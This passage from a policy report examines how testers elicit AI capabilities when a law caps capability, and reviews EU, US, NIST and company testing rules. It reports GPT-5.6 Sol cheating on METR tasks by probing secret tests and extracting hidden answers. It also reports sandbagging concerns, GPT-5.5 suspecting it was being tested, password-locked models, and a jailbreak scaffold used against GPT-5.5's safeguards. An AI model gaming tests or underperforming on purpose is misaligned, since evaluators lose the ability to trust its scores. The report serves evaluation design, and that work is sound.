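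Other results show little gain from a larger budget. When METR quadrupled the budget for Claude Opus 4.5, the model's time horizon barely changed, and on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model levelled off within the usual budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), doubling the budget from 2.5 million to five million tokens barely increased successes on hacking tasks. That last result conflicts with AISI's less than it seems to, because one doubling is a weak test. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, and that about 8% of its tasks were first solved between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

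Runs at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, which almost any attacker could afford. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI, suggests finding the budget at which the total cost per success is lowest. That budget is economical, but someone who needs only one success may pay well above the minimum. For a ceiling, it is safer to raise the budget until the score stops rising, and to treat a score that is still rising as a lower bound.

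### Runs in which the model cheated

The score depends on which runs count as successes, as well as on how many runs the tester allows. In June, METR (2026) published three time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs. These estimates are in hours of a skilled person's work on the tasks, not the model's running time.

| How METR scored runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
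|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other test results and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors.

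Suppose that in 100 runs, a model succeeds without cheating in 50, cheats in 20 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% (50 out of 80) if the cheating runs are excluded. Under a ceiling of 60%, the model is legal only if cheating counts as failure.

Scoring cheating as failure makes sense for a product comparison, because it denies a developer credit for work the model did not do. Under a legal ceiling, the developer wants a low score, so the same rule rewards it when its model cheats, even though the model may have been able to do the task honestly. Scoring cheating as success can overstate capability, because a model that copies an answer from the test's files may not have been able to work it out. Excluding the runs can leave a set of tasks that is too easy, because a model may cheat most on the tasks that are hardest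 for it. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

The better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a clearer instruction may help too. The method for detecting cheating also needs to be checked, because a cheat that nobody notices counts as an honest success. In its February comparison of scaffolds, METR had a language model scan every run and people review the ones it flagged. Where a rerun is impossible, the honest score is only a lower limit on the model's capability, so in the invented example a regulator would have no basis for certifying that the model falls below 60%.

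The cheating is also evidence about the model, because breaking into a test's hidden files takes some of the skill targeted by a ban on systems able to "circumvent" or "subvert" human authorities. It should therefore be counted separately, so that the regulator can weigh it under that part of the law without adding it to the programming score.

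## Deciding how much effort to spend on elicitation

A tester can almost always improve a prompt or scaffold by working on it longer. Suppose two engineers get a score of 52% from a model in a week, and ten engineers get 66% from it in three months. A legal ceiling of 60% would permit the model based on the first test and ban it based on the second. Testers broadly agree on what elicitation involves, but it is much harder to say when they have done enough.

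The most detailed public account is METR's (2024) set of guidelines for testing dangerous autonomous abilities. METR called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation that followed it. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers similar ground more briefly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, built on this work in *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* formally excludes tests of agents, but notes that much of its advice applies to them too.

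### Running a campaign

Testers divide the tasks before they start tuning. The International Network recommends three sets with no tasks in common: two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Nobody looks at the final set until tuning is over.

Those percentages are only a starting point. The Network adds that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more, and it matters a great deal for a legal test. If the tester holds back 25 of 100 tasks, the final score for a model with a true success rate of 60% has a standard error of nearly ten points. Reducing that to 2.5 points requires holding back almost 400 tasks.

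The next step is a baseline run with a plain scaffold. At minimum, METR says, the scaffold should give the model room for a chain of thought, a command line whose output it can read, and some way to manage tasks that outgrow its context. METR also advises running a well-known older model through the whole procedure to check that its score is sensible. For a ceiling, that older model's run also provides the comparison with an old, legal model.

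The testers then need to read the transcripts, which record everything the model read, wrote and did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether an engineer could get the model to solve more tasks, or how much each further unit of effort would gain. If a model scores 40% because it stops halfway through the harder tasks, it may have a lot of room for quick improvement, but it has little if the cause is that it misunderstands them.

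METR sorts the failures into three groups and treats each differently.

| METR's name | Examples | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly any task | The scaffold cuts off the instructions; the model refuses; the model submits unchecked work with most of its budget left | Fixes it wherever it appears, even in the final test |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a technical concept, or cannot use information from earlier in the task | Tries to fix it on the tuning tasks, then lets any remaining failures stand |
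| Tradeoff: easy to fix for one task, but the fix may harm others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either fixes it everywhere, or fixes it on the tuning tasks and lets the rest stand |

METR classes a failure of disposition as spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could notice and correct it, and if the model keeps erring in the same direction. Some cases are still hard to classify. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. A line in the prompt telling the model to reconsider might fix that, but it might also make the model abandon good plans, which would make this a tradeoff rather than a spurious failure.

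Whether a failure is labelled real or spurious can determine whether a model is legal. Suppose a model scores 55 out of 100 and ten of its failures look like that one. The score stays at 55 if the tester labels them real, but rises to 65 if the tester labels them spurious and counts them as successes, which METR's guidelines allow. The guidelines also allow the tester to fix the problem and rerun the task, or to patch the run and let it continue from that point. Under a ceiling, rerunning is better where possible, because the model may fail for another reason once the problem is fixed.

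The testers then fix the most important causes of failure on the tuning tasks, run the model again, read the new transcripts, and repeat. The Network wants them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, including any settings they discarded. Researchers at the AI Security Institute report negative results as well as positive ones, partly so that colleagues do not repeat the work.

METR's rule is to run several versions of a scaffold and use the best, or to run a few and justify the choice. Its 2026 comparison tested commercial products against its own scaffolds. Preliminary runs had suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each product with what was probably the stronger of its own scaffolds for that model.

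**Fine-tuning** (training the finished model a little further on chosen examples) comes late in elicitation because it costs more and changes the weights. METR asks for at least enough fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. It matters most to a ceiling if outsiders could also fine-tune the model, because the developer has published the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service.

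Fine-tuning can also reveal a model's hidden abilities. Researchers have studied this by hiding an ability on purpose. *The Elicitation Game*, for example, trained models to show an ability only when given a password. Studies of this kind have generally found fine-tuning more dependable than prompting for recovering hidden abilities. METR suggests using a password-locked model to check the testers, who should get the same score with or without the password.

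*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out a limit to this. Fine-tuning needs examples of the right behaviour, and nobody can supply examples of a skill that no human has. That would be a serious gap in a test for superintelligence, but it matters less for a test of known kinds of hacking.

Finally, the testers run the finished set-up on the tasks they held back. METR's advice partly conflicts with the Network's at this step, because METR lets testers repair spurious failures that first appear in the final test. The two are compatible only if the repair uses no knowledge of the tasks. Restoring a truncated instruction, for example, is harmless. METR's borderline case is a browsing tool that fails to show an important part of one web page. METR counts this as a weakness of the agent, even though it resembles a bug, because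 special code for that page would fit the scaffold to the task.

METR then wants the testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to find one.

### What later effort has found

Other teams have sometimes gotten much higher scores from the same model. According to Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in CyberSecEval 2, a hacking test. Google's Project Naptime then ran the model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. A regulator with a ceiling of 50% would have passed GPT-4 Turbo by 45 points on the original result and banned it on the retest.

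Extra attempts account for only the last 29 points of that gain, so most of it came from the scaffold. But a first score of 5% suggests the original set-up suited the task badly, and a tester cannot expect a second team to multiply every score by fourteen. In a less extreme case from Pimpale and colleagues (2025), which Starace cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

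The trend since then is less clear. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared the best outside scaffolds for SWE-bench with a minimal one. The advantage peaked in late 2024, when the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. By the end of 2025 the two seemed to be converging. The Institute could not tell whether scaffolds mattered less, the test had become too easy, or scaffold developers had not yet caught up with the newest models. METR's failure to gain anything from Claude Code and Codex fits the first explanation, but ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra, from a year later, do not.

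Small errors in a test's settings can also add up to a large underestimate of what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) calculates that if a test has nine settings and each preserves 95% of the model's capability, the test captures 0.95⁹, or 63%, of that capability. At 90% each, it captures 39%. This assumes that the losses multiply. In practice, a good setting can make up for a poor one, as when a model with a command line writes a tool it lacks. Even so, testers who check each setting separately and find only small problems may still get a score that is much too low.

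### Letting a program do the search

Engineers can leave much of the tuning to a program that runs an **automated scaffold search**. The program runs a scaffold on the tuning tasks and gives the transcripts of the failures to a language model, which rewrites part of the scaffold, such as a prompt, the rule for trimming the context or the code that controls when to stop. The program tests the new version, keeps it if it scores better, and repeats the process. It may develop several different designs at once so that it doesn't spend the whole search improving a poor one. The Network's document mentions the simplest form, in which a language model rewrites only the prompt.

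Most of the cost of a search comes from running each new version on the tasks. AISI paid an average of $10 a run for its longest hacking runs. At that price, testing 200 versions on 100 tasks would cost $200,000. Screening all 200 on 20 tasks and running only the best ten on all 100 would cost $50,000. Either approach would cost a small fraction as much on short tasks.

An automated search is useful to a regulator because it does not depend on how motivated the testers are. It tries as many versions as its operator pays for, and it can log every one. But outsiders can pay for the same kind of search, so a regulator that tests only with handwritten scaffolds may soon fall behind them.

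The search program will keep any change that raises the score, even if the change fools the grader or adds a hint that fits only the tuning tasks, so someone has to read the winning scaffold and its transcripts. A search that tries hundreds of versions also has many chances to find one that scored well by luck.

### When the best scaffold is only the luckiest

Picking the best of several scaffolds inflates a score just as picking the best of several prompts does. Suppose a tester tries 20 scaffolds on 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 60% with each scaffold. Each score has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the highest of 20 independent draws is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The top scaffold will therefore score about 69% on average, although it is no better than the rest.

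The size of the error depends on how many scaffolds the tester tries and how many tasks each one attempts. The figures below give the average score of the top-scoring scaffold when every scaffold has a true success rate of 60% and the results are independent.

| Scaffolds tried | 100 tasks | 400 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| 20 | 69% | 65% | 63% |
| 200 | 73% | 67% | 64% |

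If 20 scaffolds all attempt the same 100 tasks, and differences between tasks explain a third of the variance in results, the best scaffold's score averages between 67% and 68%.

With a ceiling of 65%, a legal model tested with a single scaffold scores above the ceiling by luck in about 13% of tests. If it is tested with 20 independent scaffolds and judged by its highest score, it would be wrongly banned about 94% of the time.

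Testing on held-back tasks corrects this error. The tester picks the best scaffold on the tuning tasks, then runs only that scaffold on the held-back ones. The chance results that helped it win do not carry over, so its score on the held-back tasks averages 60%. That score still has its own standard error, but it is not biased upwards.

The correction keeps real improvements. Suppose instead that the scaffolds do differ, with true rates spread around 60% by a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 20 will then score about 73% on the tuning tasks. Roughly half of that 13-point lead is luck, so it will average about 67% on held-back tasks. A regulator that distrusted tuning and reported the average scaffold's score would miss about 7 points of real capability, which outsiders could find for themselves.

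If a tester dislikes the final score, goes back to tuning and reruns the held-back tasks, those tasks are no longer held back, because the tester is now using them to choose a scaffold. After five such rounds with equally good scaffolds, luck adds nearly six points to the best result on 100 tasks. The tester needs either new tasks after each return to tuning or a rule, written beforehand, that only the first result counts.

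A scaffold may do better in tuning than in the final test because of luck, or because it has become so specialised that it does worse on new tasks than a simpler scaffold would. METR treats a large drop from tuning to the final test as a warning, and suggests also running a version with less tuning. This check matters more under a ceiling, because overfitting can push the final score below what the model would have got in the plain scaffold.

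### When to stop

Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have drawn out all of a model's ability, and conclude that a test can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. METR does not require its testers to be certain that they have found everything. In its guidelines, it accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week.

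A small team can easily miss a big improvement that outsiders later find. Suppose each new strategy has a 2% chance of producing one. A team that tries ten strategies has an 18% chance of finding at least one big improvement, while outsiders who try a hundred between them have an 87% chance. A popular model will attract far more than a hundred attempts after release, and anyone who finds a good strategy can publish it.

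A fixed budget of effort is the easiest stopping rule to enforce, because an auditor can check the work against timesheets and every developer faces the same demand. METR designed its guidelines so that a small, experienced team could, by its estimate, follow them within a month. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study, and less on the others.

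But a month of work doesn't guarantee good elicitation. One team may find the main fault on the second day, while another spends the whole month on trivial wording. Some models also need longer than others. In 2024 METR had access to OpenAI's o1 for a limited period, and many failures still looked fixable when it ended, so METR could not confidently say how capable the model was. If the budget runs out while failures still look fixable, a regulator would be wrong to treat a low score as a pass.

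Another rule is to stop when further work brings little improvement. Suppose the scores on the tuning tasks after each of five weeks are 48%, 57%, 62%, 64% and 65%. The weekly gains are 9, 5, 2 and 1 points. If they keep roughly halving, all future weeks together will add about one more point, so stopping after week five seems reasonable.

Such a smooth curve is rare with 100 tasks, because the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about seven points, so a two-point gain looks the same as a two-point loss. A flat curve also reflects only the changes that the team tried. Someone who had spent a month rewording prompts for GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2 might well have seen no progress and stopped near 5%. METR's own rule is to stop once the testers have fixed the five main causes of failure and new ones are appearing. This usefully bases the decision on the transcripts,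 but it still depends on someone correctly identifying the five causes.

The remaining option is to ask who might misuse the model and elicit its capabilities at least as well as they could. Barnett and Thiergart say that in any test of misuse, the evaluators must beat the attackers. The AI Security Institute describes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give an example from hacking, in which a developer would have to show that its model does not enable a technical person with no security training to do the work of a cybersecurity apprentice.

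Of the three rules, only this one is based on what a ban on misuse is meant to prevent. It also lets the effort vary with the danger. A skilled team with a month can probably get more out of a model than an amateur can, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that it can outdo a hostile state, whose abilities are secret anyway. Testers can gain an advantage from things outsiders lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose it if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

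An amateur outsider can use a good scaffold that an expert has put online, so the tester should have the skill of the most skilled person likely to publish one, but the amateur's money and knowledge of the subject. The rule fits less well when a law is concerned with AI systems acting against people on their own, as the American and British bills partly are. No outside user limits what such a system can do, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out.

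A regulator can combine these rules. "A realistic outsider" is too vague for an auditor to check, but the regulator can use it to decide how many weeks, how much computing power and what kind of access to require. If the score is still climbing when the budget runs out, the budget was too small.

### When the developer wants a low score

Competition normally gives developers a reason to invest in elicitation. A developer selling a model wants to show the highest score it can defend, and will pay engineers to find it. OpenAI announced Astra with the higher of its two ARC-AGI-3 scores. Under a law that banned models scoring above 80%, it would have had a strong incentive to submit the lower one.

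A developer that wants a low score could get one without lying. It could stop elicitation a week early, accept the default reasoning effort, or classify a borderline failure as real rather than spurious. It could also overfit a scaffold to the tuning tasks and report the disappointing result on the held-back ones. These decisions are each easy to defend, and engineers who know which result their employer hopes for may make them without intending to deceive.

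METR's guidelines already cover some of this, because developers had reasons to want low scores on danger tests even without a ceiling. If testers' decisions to exclude or repeat runs significantly lower the total score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. It worries especially about testers who dismiss successes as flukes. A tester who says that a model had memorised a task must produce specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a published solution. A high score alone is not enough. Testers may revise and rerun a task for being too easy only if the code has a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task is easier than they had thought.

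Outside testers often depend on the developer for some of their information. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it based its conclusion partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's expected capabilities and how OpenAI had elicited them. Relying on such statements is sensible when the developer has no strong reason to mislead, but they need independent support if the assessment decides whether the developer may sell the model.

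A regulator can look for several signs of weak effort. All of them can have innocent causes.

| Sign of weak effort | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| The model follows instructions or uses tools worse than its predecessor | The developer trained it for a different tool format |
| It fails many easy tasks | Someone misjudged how hard the tasks are |
| The same fixable failure keeps appearing in the final transcripts | The testers fixed it in tuning, but the fix did not carry over |
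| Exclusions and reruns lower the total | The grader had been accepting wrong answers |
| The score is well below the one in the developer's advertising | The advertised test used other tasks or allowed more attempts |
| The log has no discarded settings, or leaves out the reasoning effort or the scaffold | Poor record-keeping |
| A second team quickly raises the score | The second team chose a lucky scaffold |

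Poor record-keeping is common. Gringras and Salahshoor examined published evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was turned on. A missing setting is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, though it is a good reason to reject the test.

The surest of these signs is a second team that does better. A regulator could encourage such attempts by paying outsiders, through a contract or an open contest, for every point they add to the developer's score. The payment should depend on results on held-back tasks, or the prize will go to the luckiest entrant. Paying for points also gives outsiders a reason to build their own knowledge of how to solve the tasks into the scaffold, so the regulator should also run the winning scaffold with an older, legal model to check whether that model's score rises too.

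## What existing AI rules and company policies require

A drafter writing the testing clauses of a capability ceiling can borrow from existing texts. The European Union has detailed wording on elicitation, and American bills, government guidance and company documents address parts of the same subject. These texts are meant to establish which developers have safety duties or to help testers do their work, not to support a ban on capability, so wording that works well in them can still fail in a ban.

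### The European trigger

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that depends on "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Each new leading model therefore raises the standard. That suits a rule aimed at the leading developers, but a prohibition with the same definition would outlaw any model that equalled the current leader, even if that leader's capabilities were modest.

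The word "recorded" also leaves open which elicitation conditions count. GPT-6 Astra has recorded scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so a new model that scores 80% exceeds one but not the other. The Act partly avoids this problem by presuming systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The people who drafted the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter doubted that this threshold would stay suitable. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies.

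According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models or order recalls were to follow a year later. The Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers that don't follow it can show compliance with the Act in other ways. The Code's drafters wanted the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, to keep issuing guidance on compliance. Before copying the Code's terms, anyone drafting a legal ceiling should look for that guidance and for any enforcement decisions, because the Code leaves several of them open.

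### What the Code requires of testers

Appendix 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies that sign to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by **sandbagging**, or doing badly on purpose. Examples of these techniques include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changes to the scaffold, tools and computing power a model uses while it works.

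There is some reason to worry that models will deliberately underperform on tests, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Apollo, an outside evaluator, in which GPT-5.5 had reason to think that a high score might block its release or lead to its abilities being removed. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, compared with none of the control samples. Its correct answers may therefore partly reflect that suspicion.

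The Code also sets two minimum levels of effort. Testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are studying. They must also "match the expected use context", for instance with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". To work out the expected use, a company must consider the products it plans for the model, as well as products built on similar models if it knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

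The expected-use requirement would probably have determined which of Astra's two scores counts. The 62.7% came from a test without Astra's usual memory features, which does not match the model's expected use, so a company could not rely on that score alone. The Code does not name a scaffold, so nobody has to amend it each time the products change.

The misuse requirement is weaker than it looks because the company writes the scenario. If the scenario involves an amateur working alone, the company has to match only an amateur's skill to meet this requirement, though it must still meet the state-of-the-art standard.

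Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory must consider, but it may involve no misuse actor for testers to match. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that this is a serious gap, because testers assessing what a system could do on its own would have to get close to the "true limit" of its capabilities, and there is no clear way to justify a claim to have done so.

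The Code is more specific about the resources for testing. Evaluation teams need suitable expertise, such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience in the field. They also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, and enough engineering support to fix software bugs and refusals that would lower the score. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, which is close to METR's estimate that a small team could follow METR's guidelines within a month. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the company searches for them early and finds none, or the model is exempt. The Code sets no minimum number of attempts or minimum token budget.

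### The Code's comparison with an older model

A "similarly safe or safer model" is exempt from outside testing. To qualify, a model must score no higher than a safe reference model on a set of light-weight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

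This clause is a useful precedent for a ceiling, because a regulator also needs to compare new models with old, legal ones. But it does not expressly require the company to run both models under the same conditions, so a company might compare its new model's score in a plain scaffold with the reference model's score in an elaborate one. The Code's general requirement of scientific rigour probably prohibits this, but a criminal statute should state the requirement for equal conditions expressly.

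The margin of error also needs a number. Suppose a company compares a new model with an equally capable older one on five independent benchmarks. Ignoring ties, the new model has only about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of scoring no higher than the older one on every benchmark, so without some margin the exemption would almost never apply. Making the margin negligible would take more than a light-weight evaluation. If both models succeed on about 60% of tasks, reducing the standard error of the difference to one percentage point takes about 4,800 tasks per benchmark.

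### American bills and state laws

S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the AGORA archive, requires testers to match or exceed "anticipated" jailbreaking techniques, so they cannot rely only on published methods. Jailbreaking can involve building a scaffold. According to OpenAI's playbook, AISI's experts used Codex to build a custom scaffold for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. The scaffold inserted a reusable bypass into the conversation and kept it there from one turn to the next. A tester who has to match real attackers may therefore have to build a scaffold too, though its purpose would be to overcome refusals.

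The bill's tests would be "standardized and classified". Standardized tests make results easier to compare. Classification keeps the tasks out of models' training data, but it also stops outsiders from checking how well the testers elicited a model's capabilities. The programme would add independent assessments and blind evaluations where feasible. It would update its recommendations to Congress every year, but the bill sets no schedule for retesting a model. However, the bill's duties also apply to anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. That might include someone who builds a major new scaffold, because the bill counts a program or tool as a system.

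A 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would leave more to developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, developers with revenue above $500 million would write and publish their own procedures for assessing catastrophic risk. Each would hire a licensed auditor to check that the procedures are adequate and that the developer follows them. The summary mentions no elicitation conditions.

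The draft could still influence elicitation through the auditors' licences. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would issue the licences and could revoke one for "obsolete methods". An auditor that accepted a test with a scaffold two years out of date might lose its licence. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody could sue the auditor over losses caused by a model it had audited. A developer subject to a ceiling wants a low score, so this arrangement gives the auditor little reason to push for stronger elicitation.

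California's SB 53 similarly relies on a safety framework that the developer writes and publishes. For three years, the federal draft would override state laws that specifically target AI model development. Those may well include SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so a drafter using them as precedents should check both whether they would be overridden and what their final texts require of testers.

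### Company frameworks and OpenAI's advice to testers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks that tie their precautions to what their models can do. According to a 2024 description by Barnett and Thiergart, the companies' testers think of ways a system could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the company takes some action, such as withholding it. If the testers can't get the model to do the tasks, the company treats it as probably safe. The safeguard therefore depends on how well the testers elicit the model's capabilities.

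A useful comparison of the rules and policies now in force covers whose skill the testers must match and how much margin the company keeps for improvements that others find later. METR (2025) outlined a framework, based on the EU Code, that included state-of-the-art elicitation, trigger points for lighter and full evaluations, and "appropriate safety margins".

The word "appropriate" allows very different margins. Suppose two companies regard a score of 60% on some test as dangerous. One expects later scaffolds to add 12 points, so it should take precautions at 48%, while the other expects them to add 3 and will wait until 57%. Both could call their margin appropriate, and nobody will know which was right until outsiders have worked on the model for some months.

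A company's test reports can be more informative than its framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' reported elicitation with the Code's requirements. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A drafter can turn details like these into checkable conditions.

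OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators is more precise about scaffolds than the EU Code. It says evaluators should use the "strongest credible elicitation setup" to show what a system can do at its best, with the scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare systems, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one scaffold for all systems or a fixed group of scaffolds chosen in advance. OpenAI considers building a new scaffold for each system and task ideal but impractical at present.

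OpenAI has evaluators of its own models run at least a baseline in Codex. This is a sensible minimum because it stops testers from relying only on a bare interface that few users would choose. Limiting tests to Codex would be a poor choice, though, because it was never the best of the scaffolds that Li and colleagues tried with Astra.

The playbook also covers budgets. On AISI's simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI advises evaluators to call such a result a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost per success when a user can keep trying. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $10, each success costs $500 on average. That is a low price for a successful attack on a company, so a model that scores 2% can still be dangerous.

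OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the reasoning setting, tools, scaffold, safeguards, turns, tokens, retries, time and cost, and explain how the evaluators handled cheating and refusals. A regulator could adopt this list almost unchanged as a disclosure rule, but it is company advice that OpenAI can revise at any time.

### NIST's guidance

NIST's guidance on testing is voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST announced the first public draft of AI 800-2, its main document on testing, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited that draft, which suggests that NIST had not yet finalized it.

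According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), AI 800-2 has four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization, which is NIST's term for elicitation. These principles can conflict, as they do when choosing between a reference scaffold and a fitted one.

The International Network resolves part of the conflict by separating how a model produces its answers from how testers score them. Under its approach, scoring should always be comparable, but prompts and settings may differ between models if the purpose is to find out what each can do. A regulator could then fit the scaffold to each model and still score every developer's results the same way.

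The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats repeated trials mainly as a way to increase certainty. In a study of 14 models, they ran each task five times and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. Unreliability is a clear drawback for a company choosing a product, but it is less reassuring under a ceiling because an attacker may be able to retry. The draft allows for this by noting that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior".

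The decision to allow internet access also has large consequences. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI warns evaluators that models may find the answers online. A ceiling test cannot always cut the connection, because some dangerous tasks need it, so the regulator may have to block particular sites or write new tasks.

An older draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), is closer to what a ceiling needs. It recommends that evaluators maximise a model's performance through prompts, scaffolding, fine-tuning or other means. If an attacker could put more effort or resources into this than the evaluators did, the evaluators should "account for that gap" when they interpret the result. A measured score may therefore need an upward correction, but the draft provides no formula for one.

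NIST's newer draft, AI 200-2, instead gives organisations a method for building evaluations around their own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That flexibility helps a hospital choose software, but a legal ceiling needs the same test conditions for every developer.

### Which gaps matter more for a ban

| Text | Object tested | Required effort | Scaffold named? | Attempts | Retesting |
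|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Model, in its expected use | At least state of the art; match misuse actors | No, but equivalent to expected use | No number | Trigger points, in METR's outline |
| S. 2938 (AGORA) | "Model, program, or tool" | Match or exceed anticipated jailbreaking | No | No number | No schedule for a model |
| Federal draft, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan | Frontier model | Developer's procedures, checked by an auditor | No | No number | New report for each new model |
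| OpenAI playbook | Model with its settings, tools, scaffold and safeguards | Strongest credible set-up within a budget | Codex, as a minimum for OpenAI's models | Report the number | No schedule |
| AI 800-1 draft (U.S. AI Safety Institute) | Model, alone and inside a product | Maximise performance; allow for attackers' resources | No | No number | During and after training, and once in a product |
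| International Network guidance | Model, mostly without agent tools | Enough for the purpose of the test | No | Report the number and scoring rule | No schedule |

Leaving the number of attempts unspecified matters far more for a ban than for a duty to manage risk. Under the EU Code, a developer whose model scored low with one attempt and high with five could adopt safeguards strong enough for the higher score. A ban does not allow that option, and the American bill proposes prison sentences, so a developer needs to know beforehand which test applies.

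Retesting raises a similar problem. When a developer under the Code finds that a new scaffold makes its model more capable, it can reassess the risk and add protections. Under a ban, the same discovery could make a model illegal after thousands of customers are already using it. The law would have to specify whether later discoveries count, from what date, and what the developer must then do. A drafter cannot copy these rules from the texts in the table, because none of them needed to include such rules.

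Developers can also be given more discretion under a duty to manage risk than under a ban. A company that has to choose safeguards has some use for an accurate measurement, even if it would prefer a flattering one. Under a ban, a high score means the company loses the product, so letting it write the misuse scenario, choose the benchmarks or select its own auditor is much more dangerous.

A ban on a capability, however, does not need everything the Code requires. Under Appendix 3.3, companies must test whether their safeguards withstand jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. These tests are essential if a company may release a dangerous model behind good safeguards, but if the law forbids the capability itself, the model is illegal however strong its safeguards are.

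The hardest gap to fill is the lack of a standard for systems that act on their own, which are among the main targets of the superintelligence bills. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and that outside experts review the reasons for them. Development would stop if the reasons were not good enough. The developer would therefore bear the burden of uncertainty, which is arguably right for a ban on extreme danger. But they say nobody can currently justify the assumption of adequate elicitation for autonomous capabilities. A regulator that applied the rule strictly would have to stop development of any model that might have such capabilities, whatever its test scores.

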